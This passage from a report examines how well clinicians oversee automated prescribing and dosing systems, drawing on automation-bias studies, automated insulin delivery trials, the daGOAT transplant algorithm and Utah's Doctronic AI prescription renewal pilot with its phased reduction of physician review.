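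An override can be the right decision. At one academic medical centre in the review, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later assessment classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which is sensible if someone then repeats it. In some written comments, clinicians left the matter to another physician.

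These figures do not give the share of overrides that were appropriate. Measuring that requires judging each response against the patient's record. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, did something close to this in a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya. A language model read the notes of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. It issued a red alert when it classified the documented care as wrong or harmful.

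An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. That figure covers all responses, so it is not the share of overrides that were wrong. Still, these clinicians failed to use good advice more often than they were misled by bad advice.

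According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the occasional one that matters.

### The overdose at UCSF

In July 2013, staff at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of an antibiotic instead of one. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

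The boy weighed less than 40 kg, so the hospital required a dose based on weight. The resident physician ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which came to 193 mg, but the tablets contained 160 mg. The pharmacist could not round the dose by that much under hospital policy, so he asked the resident to re-enter it as 160 mg. She typed "160" without noticing that the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied the number by the boy's weight and produced an order for more than 6,000 mg.

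An overdose alert appeared. The resident dismissed it because she was used to alerts that did not matter and had just entered the number the pharmacist had given her. The order went back to the pharmacist, who was expecting the correction he had requested. He also dismissed an alert, then approved the order. A robot packed the tablets.

The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange, but a physician had ordered the dose, a pharmacist had approved it, and the barcode scan showed that the tablets matched the order. She gave them to the boy, who took them all. He had a seizure hours later but survived.

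Three professionals had checked the dose, and each had some reason to believe that someone else had already confirmed it. This matters when a system's safety is judged by its number of reviews. If three people each miss one error in ten and check independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. If the second and third rely on the first, the figure could be close to one in ten. Like the nurse, a pharmacist who receives a renewal that software proposed and a physician signed has some reason to believe that someone has already checked it.

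### Clinician, AI and both together

If a clinician's review makes AI safer, a clinician and an AI together should do better than the AI alone. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six hospital pharmacists in Singapore. The researchers wrote 40 complex cases from 16 specialties and planted 91 medication problems in them, based on errors recorded at their institution. The pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with a report from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the problem and proposed an acceptable remedy.

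Pharmacists alone found 46% of the problems, the model alone about 51%, and pharmacists with the model 61%. With few participants, the differences were not statistically significant. The benefit of working together was clearest for problems that could cause serious harm. The model alone found 52% of these, and pharmacists with the model found 66%.

The exception was dosing, where pharmacists identified 52% of problems alone but only 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues note that dosing varies between regions and that the model had not learned from carefully selected or up-to-date dosing guidance. The pharmacists had the hospital's own protocols at hand, so some may have trusted the model on questions they could have answered better themselves.

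The pharmacists also had about 12 minutes per case. The central renewal team described in the previous section averages 2.8 minutes per request, so its reviewers probably add less, although most renewals are simpler.

In diagnosis, clinicians have often failed to improve on the AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, while GPT-4 alone scored higher than physicians with or without it. In the earlier trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points above the AI-trained physicians who used it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial in which physicians improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

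The dermatology experiment helps to explain this. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they saw the AI's answers, but Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time. It was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those, so they caught about a third of its errors. But they added more errors than they removed, giving a wrong final answer in 67 cases where the AI was right, mostly because they stayed with their own first answer.

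Written cases favour the AI because they contain all the facts needed for the answer. In a clinic, a physician may know things that are not in the record, such as that a patient has stopped taking a drug or is struggling at home. That knowledge can let the physician correct even a very accurate model. A remote reviewer who has only the same chart as the software has less to add, and will have fewer errors to find as models improve.

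Better decisions may also have effects on patients' health that are hard to detect. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians with the AI were more likely to write an appropriate treatment plan. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial had no group treated by AI alone.

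### The errors that remain

The number of errors left after review depends on how many the software makes and what share the reviewer catches:

errors left = renewals × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose software proposes 10,000 renewals and 300 of them (3%) are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 120 remain, and if they catch 30%, 210 remain. These rates are illustrative, but 30% is not especially pessimistic. The physicians in the dermatology experiment caught about a third of the AI's errors. The students in the prescribing experiment caught 22% of the dangerous drugs that the software had let through, and at that rate about 230 errors would remain.

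The most important measure of a clinician's review is the share of errors missed by the software that the clinician catches. A clinician who finds most errors when working alone may find far fewer when reviewing a confidently worded draft. Agreement rates, such as those reported from Utah, do not measure how many errors reviewers catch, because a reviewer who approves everything agrees with the software every time. Evaluators can measure the catch rate only if they know which renewals were wrong, for example because they planted errors among the requests.

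Reviewers can also refuse renewals that were correct. If they wrongly refuse 1% of the 9,700 sound requests, 97 patients wait for a medicine they should have had. If they catch 30% of the wrong renewals, they stop 90. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the drugs, since a short delay matters more for an inhaler than for a cholesterol tablet.

The catch rate probably falls as software improves. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more prone to automation bias when the automation was highly accurate. Suppose the software handles 10,000 requests and its error rate falls from 3% to 1%. Because reviewers see fewer errors, the share they catch falls from 60% to 30%. Uncaught errors still fall from 120 to 70, but reviewers catch only 30 errors instead of 180. At 2.8 minutes per request, each error caught takes more than 15 hours of review, up from about two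 and a half.

Long use of AI may make reviewers even worse at catching errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI erodes the skills and attention that oversight requires. People who have to approve one step after another stop reading closely, which is known as approval fatigue. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on AI agents comes from software developers, so it is unclear how quickly clinicians who also see patients would be affected. The risk seems greatest for staff who only approve renewals.

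### What improves review

Warning people that the software makes mistakes is not enough, as the experiments with students and AI-trained physicians showed. Pointing out which piece of advice is doubtful seems to help more. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. They all diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings.

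That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light seems more useful, because it directs attention to particular cases and comes from models that may not make the same mistakes as the first. A clinic could do the same for renewals by having a second model check each draft and flag the ones that fail the check, but reviewers might then stop reading drafts with a green light.

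The certainty chart in the bottle-checking experiment had a similar purpose. Pharmacists who saw it worked faster in most situations and caught more wrong drugs when the AI's advice was right, but they also rejected more correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved. LaRocco and colleagues suggest that the software should withhold its recommendation when it has too few similar cases to draw on.

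It is less clear whether clinicians should decide before they see the AI's answer. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, because they rarely changed an answer they had already given. In the paper's own experiment with 50 pharmacists, trust fell most when the AI wrongly challenged a decision the pharmacist had already made. Deciding first also takes time, which removes much of the benefit of a draft.

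The best-supported change to alerts is to show fewer and reserve the strongest for real dangers. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission redesigned its system, cut the number of alerts by 75% and found that clinicians accepted the new system better. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels. The system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions with a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 1.0% of those with a reminder. Some of this difference is because some alerts are harder to bypass than others, and the hospital cannot make every alert mandatory without delaying prescriptions that are fine. But the figure for reminders suggests that a note about the lisinopril patient's overdue kidney test would rarely delay the renewal.

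## What can be learned from devices that dose patients automatically?

Automated insulin delivery systems adjust a patient's dose every few minutes without asking a clinician. A system that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, far too many for anyone to review. Yet randomised trials have found that these systems keep patients' glucose in a healthy range for longer than other ways of taking insulin do. These trials are probably the strongest evidence that software can dose people safely on its own. How far they apply to prescription renewal depends on why the insulin systems work.

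### How an insulin system chooses a dose

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none of it, and some people with type 2 diabetes also have to inject it. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much causes low glucose, which in severe cases leads to confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness. The right dose changes through the day with food, exercise and illness.

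An automated system combines a sensor under the skin that measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm that predicts where glucose is heading, and a pump that adjusts the flow of insulin within set limits. The two largest individual trials below used Control-IQ, the algorithm in pumps from the US company Tandem. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, Control-IQ is designed to keep glucose within a range. Users can still programme the pump's background flow of insulin and their doses for meals, and can switch on modes for sleep and exercise.

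The prediction has to account for insulin that is already in the body. Injected insulin works for several hours, so a patient whose glucose is still high an hour after a dose may already have enough insulin to bring it down. A controller that ignored this would keep adding insulin and cause a low later. A simple estimate assumes that each dose wears off at a steady rate:

active insulin = dose × (1 − hours since dose ÷ hours the insulin lasts)

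The controller can then calculate how much more the patient needs:

extra insulin = (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity − active insulin

Sensitivity is how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose. The formula assumes that the patient is not digesting a meal and that the background flow alone would keep glucose steady.

For example, a patient might have a glucose of 210 mg/dL and a target of 110 mg/dL. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and stays active for four hours. The patient took two units an hour ago, so 1.5 units are still active. With no active insulin, the patient would need 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 units. The controller subtracts the 1.5 active units and calculates a dose of 1.0 unit.

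It delivers that unit in small steps. Suppose the background flow is 0.1 units every five minutes and the controller may at most triple it. The pump first delivers 0.3 units, 0.2 of them extra. Five minutes later, the sensor reads 206, the active insulin has risen to about 1.65 units, and the controller calculates that the patient still needs about 0.75 units. It delivers another 0.2 extra units and waits for the next reading.

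Suppose the first reading had been 140 instead of 210. The formula gives 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75 units, so glucose is on course to fall to 80 and the patient already has too much insulin. The pump can't remove insulin. It can only stop the background flow, and at 0.1 units per cycle it needs almost 40 minutes to withhold 0.75 units. This is why designers make these algorithms cautious about adding insulin.

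Commercial algorithms are more elaborate. Many use model predictive control, in which the algorithm simulates the effects of different doses over the next few hours, delivers only the first step of the best plan, and repeats the calculation when a new reading arrives. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* describes a test of such an algorithm in 36 adults with type 1 diabetes. The researchers had made it less aggressive than their earlier version, but patients still spent 69% of the time in the target range, compared with 61% when they used a pump and sensor without automation. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.5% to 1.6%.

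### What the patient still does

Most of these systems need the patient to announce meals and take a dose before eating, because food can raise glucose faster than insulin from a pump can lower it. A controller that waits for the sensor to detect a meal responds too late. In type 2 diabetes, a rough estimate of the meal's size seems to be enough. Kitsios and Trakatelli (2026), in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, report that most trials relied on such estimates instead of exact carbohydrate counts.

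Patients also have to replace sensors and tubing, respond to alarms and notice when something is wrong. The American College of Physicians commentary *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) warns that the technology requires attentiveness and problem-solving. No clinician approves each dose, but a trained person wears the device all day, can often feel low blood sugar coming on, and can eat sugar to correct it.

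### What the trials found

Time in range, the usual measure in these trials, is the share of time that the sensor reads between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared Control-IQ with a pump and sensor that did not adjust doses in the same way. All 168 participants, aged 14 or over, completed the study, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*.

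Later trials extended the approach to type 2 diabetes. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) assigned two thirds of their 319 patients to Tandem's system, while the rest kept their usual injections or pump. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) tested a system that needs no meal announcements. Each patient used both the automated system and standard insulin therapy, in random order. Kitsios and Trakatelli describe a similar trial in patients on dialysis, whose kidneys no longer clear insulin normally.

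| Trial | Patients and length | Time in range with automation | Time in range without automation | Severe lows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 168 with type 1, six months | Rose from 61% to 71% | Stayed at 59% | None |
| Kudva and colleagues | 319 with type 2, 13 weeks | Rose from 48% to 64% | Rose from 51% to 52% | One, with automation |
| Daly and colleagues | 26 with type 2, eight weeks on each treatment | 66% | 32% | None |
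| Dialysis trial | 26 with type 2, 20 days on each treatment | 53% | 38% | One, while the algorithm was off |

A gain of 10 percentage points equals 2.4 hours a day. The much larger gain in Daly and colleagues' trial may not be due to automation alone, because patients on automation could see their sensor readings and those on standard therapy could not. In Kudva and colleagues' trial, everyone could use the readings, so the 14-point advantage is a better estimate of what automation adds for people who already have a sensor. However, many patients in that trial also switched from injections to a pump.

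Pooled trial results also show improvement. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 patients and found an average gain of 22 points. For type 1 diabetes, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven trials of Control-IQ and found a gain of about 12 points, with similar benefits day and night. Time spent with low blood glucose during the day did not clearly change.

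The trials provide less evidence about severe lows because these were rare. Neither group in the 2019 trial had any, so it could not show that automation prevents them. Milder lows did decrease, with time below 70 mg/dL falling from 3.6% to 1.6% with Control-IQ and from 2.9% to 2.3% without it. In Kudva and colleagues' trial, the single severe low occurred in the automated group, but that group was twice as large, so a single event would have a two-in-three chance of occurring there even if both treatments carried the same risk.

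Data from daily use fill part of this gap. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology Is Associated with a Lower Rate* found fewer episodes of severe low blood sugar and fewer cases of ketoacidosis over 12 months than historical rates would predict. Patients who choose a new device may differ from those in older studies, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Still, the apparent fall in rates is reassuring.

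Automation also had drawbacks. Patients on automation in Kudva and colleagues' trial gained 2.4 kg on average, compared with 0.9 kg in the other group. In Daly and colleagues' trial, patients worried more about low blood sugar while using the automated system, although they did not spend more time with low blood sugar. Tandem paid for Kudva and colleagues' trial, while a US government institute paid for the 2019 trial. None of the four trials in the table lasted more than six months, which is too short to measure effects on complications such as blindness or kidney failure.

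### When the sensor, pump or software fails

A feedback-controlled system can correct many dosing errors, but not an error in its measurement. If the sensor in the earlier example reads 60 mg/dL too high, the controller will steer the reading to 110 while the patient's real glucose falls to 50. Limits on each dose protect against a brief fault, since 0.2 extra units lower this patient's glucose by only 8 mg/dL, but they protect much less against a fault that lasts for hours. The patient then depends on noticing symptoms or checking glucose with a finger-prick test.

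Insulin pumps sound an alarm when they detect a blocked tube, because a blockage stops insulin from reaching the patient. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps because this alarm could go off without any blockage. The pump then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it, so a person with type 1 diabetes who slept through the alarm might go without insulin for hours. By October 28, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The injury rate can't be calculated without the number of pumps in use, but the count is high enough to show that stopping is not always safe.

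A software fault can affect many patients at once, because everyone with the same version has it. A faulty update can reach every user within days, while a careless prescriber usually harms only their own patients. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026) lists the pump recall in the FDA's most serious class and an October recall of Tandem's t:slim phone app in a less serious class.

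Designers therefore need to decide what a device does when automation stops. If the sensor signal drops out, an insulin pump can return to its programmed background rate while the patient takes over the other decisions. That rate is usually a reasonable dose because the patient and clinician chose it for that purpose, but it does not respond to changes in glucose. Patients can also come to harm while automation is off, and the severe low in the dialysis trial happened while the algorithm was not running.

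Patients rely on this fallback regularly. In the 2019 trial, the median participant had automation running 90% of the time, which leaves 2.4 hours a day without it. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* reports a median of 94% among 9,451 users, which leaves about 1.4 hours. That study included only people with 12 months of continuous data, so it probably excludes many who struggled with the device.

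### An algorithm that prescribed to transplant patients

The daGOAT trial in China tested automatic prescribing of a very different drug, ruxolitinib, which suppresses the immune system. The patients had received blood-forming cells from a partly matched donor. Immune cells from the donor can attack the patient's body, a complication called graft-versus-host disease. The daGOAT algorithm predicted each patient's risk of the severe form and prescribed ruxolitinib to prevent it.

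In *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology*, Chen and Gale (2026) explain why software might help with this decision. The algorithm tracked more than 140 clinical measurements that change over time, and people cannot weigh so many at once. In an earlier study of breast cancer treatment, specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient before recommending a transplant. The researchers analysed the specialists' recommendations and found that only three or four facts had guided them.

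The software had few options. BiotechHunter's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, a copy of the trial's registration, gives the plan for each level of risk. Moderate-risk patients took 2.5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day until at least day 60 after the transplant and stopped after day 100. Low-risk patients received only the usual preventive treatment. If a patient's infection-fighting white cell count fell dangerously low, staff could halve the dose or stop the drug until the count recovered.

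Physicians could change or refuse any prescription. Chen and Gale report that most physicians and patients agreed to let the software prescribe, and Zhang and colleagues describe compliance as high. These findings are evidence that specialists will accept such a system but, like the agreement rates discussed earlier, provide little evidence about safety.

The term "veto" can also make such a system sound more independent than it is. Zhang and colleagues propose a design for future systems in which the software fills in the whole prescription and the physician clicks "Submit" to accept it or "Void" to refuse it. Nothing goes out until the physician clicks, so this design is closer to approving a draft than to the veto design described earlier.

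The trial offers only weak evidence that the algorithm improved patients' health. According to Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, it was a phase 2 study at one hospital in Tianjin that did not randomize patients. Any comparison therefore has to be with patients treated outside the trial, who may have differed in other ways. A phase 3 trial, which aims to enroll 438 adults, should provide better evidence. It will test whether ruxolitinib helps patients whom daGOAT places at intermediate or high risk (Syfrah, 2026). A good result would support using the drug in those patients, but would not by itself show that the algorithm selects them better than a physician would.

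### What a 90-day renewal lacks

Insulin systems can work without review of each dose largely because they measure the effect of their doses. A glucose sensor that reads every five minutes produces 25,920 readings in 90 days, while a patient who receives a 90-day supply of lisinopril may have no blood pressure reading or blood test in that time.

Lisinopril doesn't need a reading every five minutes because its main risks usually develop over days or weeks. A patient who has taken the same dose safely for years may need only occasional tests, but these must still happen early enough to catch a problem before it becomes serious. An insulin system takes its next reading automatically, while renewing a lisinopril prescription doesn't ensure that the patient gets a blood test.

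Like insulin systems, renewal has the advantage of a narrow range of actions. If software may only continue the same drug at the same dose, a clinician has already judged the treatment suitable and the patient has usually tolerated it. In this respect, renewal may be safer than insulin dosing, where a large error can kill within hours. But each renewal decision commits the patient to more treatment. Renewing a once-daily tablet authorises 90 doses at once, whereas the controller in the worked example added 0.2 units and then checked again.

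That also makes errors slower to correct. If an insulin dose is too high, the sensor usually shows glucose falling in time for the pump to stop or the patient to eat. In the transplant trial, staff could use blood counts to decide when to reduce the drug. After a renewal, the next planned decision may be three months away. If nobody has added a new test or note by then, the software will use the same record and probably repeat the mistake. One wrong entry in a medication list could lead to four wrong prescriptions in a year. As with the faulty sensor, every check that relies on the wrong entry will pass.

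A safe fallback is also harder to define for renewal software than for an insulin pump. A pump that loses its sensor can continue at a rate chosen in advance. Renewal software that lacks a recent kidney test can pass the case to a clinician, but the patient may run out of tablets before the clinician answers. Like the false alarms in the Tandem pumps, a refusal meant to protect the patient can cause harm. Prescribing enough tablets for a short period, as a clinician might in this case, would often be a reasonable fallback for software too.

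The lack of measurement also makes renewal software harder to evaluate. The sensor that guides an insulin pump also records the outcome, so researchers can compare time in range across thousands of users without ordering extra tests. A renewal service automatically records how many requests it approved and how quickly, but researchers would need results from clinics, laboratories and hospitals to find out whether its patients had controlled blood pressure or avoidable kidney damage.

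## How does Utah's AI service renew a prescription?

In January 2026, the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions for Utah residents through its medical chatbot. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, so Doctronic first needed an agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Division of Professional Licensing. The final version, which all three signed in October 2025, is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

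Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* offers the service to patients whose prescriptions have run out of refills. The service therefore makes renewal decisions in the strict sense, although the agreement uses "refill" and "renewal" interchangeably. In the latest dated account, from July 2026, a physician still reviewed every renewal, though news reports often describe the service as autonomous. The agreement is designed to make it autonomous in stages.

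### Identity, bottle and dispensing record

Suppose the lisinopril patient described earlier asks Doctronic for another 90-day supply. Doctronic first tells the patient that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and where they can complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this notice, then open a free account and prove their identity through an outside service. The identity check stops one person from opening several accounts to collect several supplies.

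Next, the patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image recognition software reads the drug, dose and prescribing details and checks that the name matches the patient's verified identity. If the software can't read the label or match the name, the patient gets a message that the service can't help and an email address for technical support. The service does not pass the case to a physician at this point, so a patient with a damaged label may have to go back to their own clinic.

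The software then queries Surescripts for the patient's latest prescriptions. If it finds a newer one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. This protects a patient who photographs an old 20 mg bottle after a physician has lowered the dose to 10 mg. It works less well if a physician has stopped the drug, because there may be no newer prescription to find. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a prescription can still look active in a dispensing record after a clinician has stopped the drug. The lisinopril patient has collected the same dose on time, so the request goes ahead.

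### An eight-part history

The software now interviews the patient. Under the agreement, it has to cover eight subjects:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route
2. the condition the drug treats
3. whether the drug is working
4. side effects
5. other medicines and supplements that could interact with it
6. recent changes in health, including whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests
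7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

Some of these questions collect information that the chart-based protocols at Penn Medicine lack. For example, a patient can report that they have started taking ibuprofen, which a chart can't reveal and which can harm the kidneys when combined with lisinopril. The interview is weaker than the chart on laboratory tests. Penn's software reads the date of the last kidney test from the record, while Doctronic's has to ask the patient. If the patient says only that their blood tests were fine, the software may miss a reason to escalate, such as a last test 14 months ago.

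After the interview, the software applies "evidence-based clinical guidelines" to decide whether to renew the prescription. The agreement gives no limits for individual drugs, such as how old a kidney test may be, so outsiders can't tell what would happen to this patient. If the software approves the request and no physician has to review it first, the software sends the renewal to the patient's chosen pharmacy for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not change the dose or start a new drug. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician in person or by video, but it does not give the number.

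In January, Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, which it said covered checking identity and retrieving medical records (Medical Economics, 2026). The company uses a language model to review every conversation for errors.

### Three ways to reach a physician

The agreement provides for three kinds of escalation. The software escalates a case automatically when it is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. A label shows pharmacists that AI produced the renewal, and they can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

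Automatic escalation, a patient's request for a physician and a pharmacist's referral all depend on a problem being detected. Conflicting information triggers automatic escalation, but missing information may not create a conflict. A patient is unlikely to ask for a physician about a high potassium level they don't know they have, and the pharmacist may not be able to see it either. The pharmacist's referral also goes to the company's physician, not the original prescriber. The workflow in the agreement never includes a message to that prescriber.

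Patients whose requests the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a physician, according to Medical Economics.

### When physicians stop reviewing every renewal

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases, but later accounts describe the phases differently.

| Phase | Signed agreement | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One | Physicians review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients | 250 prescriptions in each medication group |
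| Two | Physicians review every renewal after issue, for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians review a 10% sample |
| Three | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review a random sample |

In phase one, the software only drafts an answer for a clinician to approve, which is Level I on the AMA scale. In phase two, it becomes an end-to-end system, and the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy. Physicians would still check every case, but the agreement sets no deadline.

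The state changed the agreement for phase one, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each medication group now advances separately once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Medical Economics described a similar rule in January, so Doctronic may have intended to work this way from the start.

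The change could delay full automation considerably. The drug list sorts medicines into nine classes, such as metabolic, cardiovascular and women's health. If the rule treats each class as a group, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 prescriptions, 250 in each, before the whole list can advance. Under the old rule, pre-issue review could have ended for antidepressants after 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure drugs and statins.

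But the classes are broad. The cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, and its first 250 prescriptions could be mostly for lisinopril and atorvastatin, with few or none for the riskier heart failure drugs. Physicians would then stop checking prescriptions for those riskier drugs in advance, having seen little or nothing of how the software handles them.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample in phase two, which would have physicians check only about 100 of every 1,000 renewals. The state's list of changes to the agreement does not include this sample, so the signed rule that physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients presumably still stands. The state has not explained whether the 1,000 patients are a single total or a separate count for each medication group.

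The signed agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the software, how many requests the software approves and how many reach the pharmacy successfully, but it sets no minimum for any of these measures. Moving to the next phase after 250 prescriptions therefore does not depend on how well the software performs, unless the office applies its own standard when it decides whether to approve that phase.

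Public accounts do not confirm that the pilot has moved beyond phase one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), which replied to the Utah Medical Licensing Board's (2026) call to suspend the pilot, described it as still in that phase in April 2026. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

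The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026. The state may grant up to two 12-month extensions, but its FAQ mentions neither an extension nor the start of phase two.

### The drugs on the list

The agreement lists 192 medicines. They include common treatments for high blood pressure, such as lisinopril, and for high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and over-the-counter products such as melatonin. The programme excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them.

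A few drugs on the list are odd choices for a service that continues long-term treatment. Ketorolac, for example, is a strong painkiller whose tablets people should take for no more than five days. The list does not give doses or forms, but it groups ketorolac with drugs for pain and inflammation rather than with eye drops, its other common form.

In its May 2026 memorandum, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but the list appears to include some that do. Clinicians usually check the hormone levels of patients taking levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone replacement, about once a year because too high a dose can disturb the heart's rhythm and weaken the bones. Spironolactone and the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan require the same kidney and potassium tests as lisinopril.

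The memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and to blood pressure drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, and it lists thyroid tests among the information missing from a dispensing record. Doctronic also has to ask patients whether they have had their laboratory tests, which would be unnecessary if no drug on the list needed any.

The office may have meant only drugs that need frequent or especially strict monitoring. Warfarin, lithium, digoxin and methotrexate are not on the list, so Doctronic could not have renewed the methotrexate prescription described earlier. Leaving these drugs out removes some of the most serious risks. But many drugs on the list require a yearly test, which is easy for a patient to forget.

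### Three options for access to health records

The drug list matters because the office relied on it when it decided how much of a patient's medical history Doctronic must see. The memorandum compares three options:

- **Option A** would require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's health record from another provider. If it could not, the patient would have to accept a free video appointment on their first or second visit to the platform.
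- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend record retrieval or a free video appointment. Patients could decline both and still use the service, but Doctronic would record their reasons.
- **Option C** would leave the original terms unchanged.

The office recommended Option B. Its first reason was that Option A would add little safety, because the list already left out the drugs for which a health record matters most and physicians were reviewing every renewal in phase one. The point about the list is weak, because it still includes levothyroxine, sacubitril-valsartan and other drugs that need tests. Physicians review every renewal only until phase two begins, and even in phase one, a physician who sees only the patient's answers and the dispensing record can't find an old kidney test.

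The office's second reason was that other renewals happen without a full record. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and busy clinics may approve requests without looking closely at the chart. The Mayo Clinic figures give this argument some support, although clinicians there could order an overdue test when they renewed the drug. An emergency refill is meant to cover a gap until the prescriber is available, whereas Doctronic's renewal replaces the prescriber's decision.

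In its memorandum, the office acknowledges that this comparison is limited because emergency physicians can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. It also accepts that past test results are most useful in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles.

Its third reason was that the pilot would produce useful evidence on the safety of AI renewal and on why patients can't or won't share their records. More people could take part under Option B, and their reasons for not sharing records could help the state improve record sharing elsewhere.

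The office also worried that Option A would shut out people without a regular clinician, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. That figure overstates how many would be shut out, because Option A would offer these people a free video appointment. Only patients whose records Doctronic couldn't retrieve and who refused the appointment would lose access. The appointment wouldn't itself provide a kidney test, but the physician could order one.

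A stronger rule would have required records for drugs that need tests and only encouraged records for the rest. The memorandum partly does this by proposing separate conditions for a few drugs.

### Conditions for higher-risk drugs

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about several drugs on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the office proposed the following conditions.

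| Drug | Proposed condition | Publicly confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it and similar heart rhythm drugs from the list | Flecainide removed |
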